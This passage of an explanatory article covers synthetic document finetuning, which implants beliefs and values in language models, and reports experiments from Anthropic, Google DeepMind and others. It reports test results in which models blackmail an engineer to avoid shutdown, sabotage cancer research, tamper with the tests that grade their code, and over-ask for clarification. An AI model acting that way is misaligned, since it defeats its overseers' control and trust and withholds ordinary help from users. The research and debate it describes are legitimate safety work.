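In other cases, the prompt may change what the model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning and stopped only when given strong contrary evidence or very forceful prompts. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt really changed which model Gemini believed it was, then Gemini was sincere when it falsely said it was Qwen.

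Implanting a fact doesn't remove the need to establish what a model believes. If researchers know that a model believes cakes bake at 450°F, they can give it a reason to say 350°F and label the answer a lie. But they first have to establish that the model believes the implanted fact in the context where it is supposed to be lying. Some researchers were initially optimistic about this approach but later concluded that it doesn't avoid the problem.

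Suppose researchers collect 100 answers of "350°F" and label them all as lies, but implantation was partial and the implanted fact was active in only 70. In the other 30, the model drew on its old knowledge, so the answer was honest. A perfect lie detector would flag 70 answers and appear to miss 30% of the lies. A crude detector that only detected the instruction to say 350°F in the prompt would flag all 100, and it would score higher as long as the honest examples contained no such instruction.

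Researchers might want a model that hides its implanted belief more persistently, as a dangerous model would. But training it to hide the belief removes the answers that would show whether the implantation had worked. The paper suggests using beliefs that affect more than the model's assertions. For example, a model can learn that its user is a woman and reveal this in its advice, even after learning never to state it. Such advice is better evidence than a statement, although a model playing a part could produce it too.

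### Teaching a model about its own values

Developers also use synthetic documents to teach a model how it is supposed to behave, and the claims in these documents can become true. If the documents say that Claude doesn't blackmail people, and the model accepts this and acts accordingly, the claim is true. If the model said this about itself but acted differently, the claim would be false in the situations that matter.

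*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work of this kind at Anthropic. The researchers wrote documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and added fictional stories about AIs that live up to it. One test put the model in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the constitution doesn't mention such scenarios and the stories weren't about blackmail.

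Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that training had done more than teach them to recite the text. The improvement persisted when Kutasov and colleagues trained the models further with reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour.

The researchers also tried the more obvious remedy of training on scenarios similar to the test. About 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypot tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%. But conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma did just as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Claude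 Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitation honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the test scenario can produce good behaviour that is largely confined to similar scenarios.

The documents' effect was also incomplete. Models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with Claude. In a related test, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research less often when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. Companies often give their own names to the assistants they build on a model, so values that depend on the name "Claude" could weaken in ordinary use.

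Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team tried a similar approach in 2026 on Gemini 3 Flash. It trained the model on documents describing a Gemini with certain good traits, and on conversations in which the assistant displayed them. The team then ran four tests that differed from the training material:

- a therapy conversation with a user whose delusions become more extreme
- a task that tempts the model to break rules to meet a target
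- a scenario that threatens the model's autonomy or conflicts with its goals
- a five-turn conversation with an auditor trying to make it violate a trait

The conversations improved results on all four tests. The documents improved results on most of them and often added to the effect of the conversations. But the documents were harder to get right, and the team spent weeks on versions that failed or badly damaged the model's abilities. The team's early models could list the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. A test of recall would have missed this gap, which Apollo also found with implanted facts.

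A trait can also spread too far. When the team tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of vague requests, the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?" Each training example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time. Another version became worse at using tools, which someone running a safety test could mistake for a principled refusal to use them.

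Later training may also weaken the documents' effect. In early experiments for *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents claiming that Claude often exploits flaws in how its work is scored, which is called reward hacking. The documents contained no demonstrations, but they made the models do this more. Realistic chat training afterwards removed nearly all the worst effects, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code, and weakened the others. After one kind of chat training, the models showed little sign of seeking reward, but those that had seen the documents became much more reward-seeking when a later round of training encouraged reward hacking. A developer who tests only the finished chat model could miss this hidden influence.

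### Trust and disclosure

Deceiving a model may cause problems even when it works. Wang and colleagues note that current models often express discomfort at the idea of learning false information. They also worry that models might come to distrust what people tell them. They advise caution in using SDF outside research, and recommend that anyone who uses it on a widely deployed model tell the public and the model that they have done so, without necessarily saying which facts are false.

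Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought this did not go far enough. In an online exchange with Sam Marks of Anthropic, a co-author, he called the method a broadly bad idea that would set people and models against each other, make models more paranoid and distressed, and produce brittle beliefs. He compared the models to Communist Party members in Soviet Russia, who learned what *Pravda* printed and repeated it when appropriate. He doubted that they really believed it, and thought a model that reflected on its synthetic facts might likewise see through many of them.

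Marks accepted the first two concerns for widely deployed models but not for research models. He thought disclosure would remove most of the harm. If a virology professor announced on the first day that the course contained some false information to hinder anyone planning to build a weapon, students would still trust the professor on other matters. He considered brittleness an open empirical question. The model was trained on documents that looked like web pages rather than on scripted replies, but the chat assistant still adopted the facts. When told about the technique, it could not identify which of its beliefs were implanted.

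Kulveit doubted that research could be kept separate from real use, because good safety tests resemble it, and a model that expects lies in tests may expect them in real use too. He agreed that the brittleness of implanted beliefs is an empirical question. But he pointed out that some models have learned to say that they have no goals or self-awareness, and that reflection can lead them to question such statements. He expected implanted beliefs to become less stable as models get better at examining their own thinking.

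Marks replied that research involves fewer copies of a model, and that developers mainly need models acting in the real world to believe them, for example to make agreements with them. Laboratories already tell research models many false things. He said he was unsure about this, because a deployed model might suspect that it was still in a test.

Kulveit was mainly concerned with honesty rather than the models' preferences. Developers control finetuning and use it to instruct the model, whereas the web is full of falsehoods and users sometimes lie. If developers admitted to lying in finetuning, the model would learn that even its most trustworthy source was unreliable. Marks asked whether Kulveit would object equally to mixing false documents into pretraining or editing a model's weights directly, and whether a disclosure limited to virology would damage trust on other subjects.

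Some later results bear on the dispute about brittleness. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama 3.3 70B to rate the synthetic documents, and it judged most sets highly artificial. Kulveit was therefore right that a model can tell that such documents are synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Slocum and colleagues also pasted Wang and colleagues' post about SDF into the system prompts of finetuned models. This did not weaken the implanted facts, so disclosure may do little to reduce SDF's effectiveness, at least for plausible facts in these models. But the question about surprising beliefs often exposed the implanted fact, so Marks's observation that models can't pick out their synthetic beliefs doesn't hold for every way of asking.

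None of this settles whether models will trust their developers' later statements if the developers disclose the implantation. Partial implantation makes the problem worse, because a model that uses a false fact in one task and recognizes it as false in another has been deceived and also has evidence of the deception.

### More capable models

The models that most worry safety researchers are more capable than the ones in these experiments. So far, implantation has not become harder as models have grown. Wang and colleagues got steady results for egregious facts across three Claude models, and the same pattern held for OpenAI's GPT models and for a series of models that differed only in size.

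Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. On direct questions, larger models accepted the facts about as readily as smaller ones. When the models had to choose between the true and false versions, the larger ones favoured the false version more. The largest model in the GPT-4.1 series also showed the strongest belief, although the researchers had to train that series on conversations because OpenAI didn't offer training on plain documents. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from the same amount of finetuning.

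The results on choosing between versions of a fact are especially relevant to partial implantation because the gravity model failed at that task. They are some evidence that greater model size narrows the gap between using a fact and defending it. But the comparison covered only six facts, two of them egregious, and included no long tasks in which a model could come across evidence against them.

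Results for documents about a model's own conduct are less consistent. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, documents describing Claude as a reward hacker increased reward hacking at every model size but one, and documents saying that Claude never reward hacks reduced it at every size but a different one. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. Kutasov and colleagues have used their methods on every Claude model released since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but they say they have no systematic evidence about scale.

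There are also reasons to expect the trend to change. Sutradhar and Roger, who tested models with at most 27 billion parameters, think more capable models may be harder to convince because they hold their existing knowledge more firmly and are better at noticing conflicts with it. Wang and colleagues say that advanced models might recover the truth through introspection, a better understanding of the world, or knowledge of SDF. GPT-4.1, the most capable model in Slocum and colleagues' comparison, dates from April 2025. Models have since become much better at long reasoning and independent research, the abilities a model would need to work out that an implanted fact conflicts with everything else it knows.
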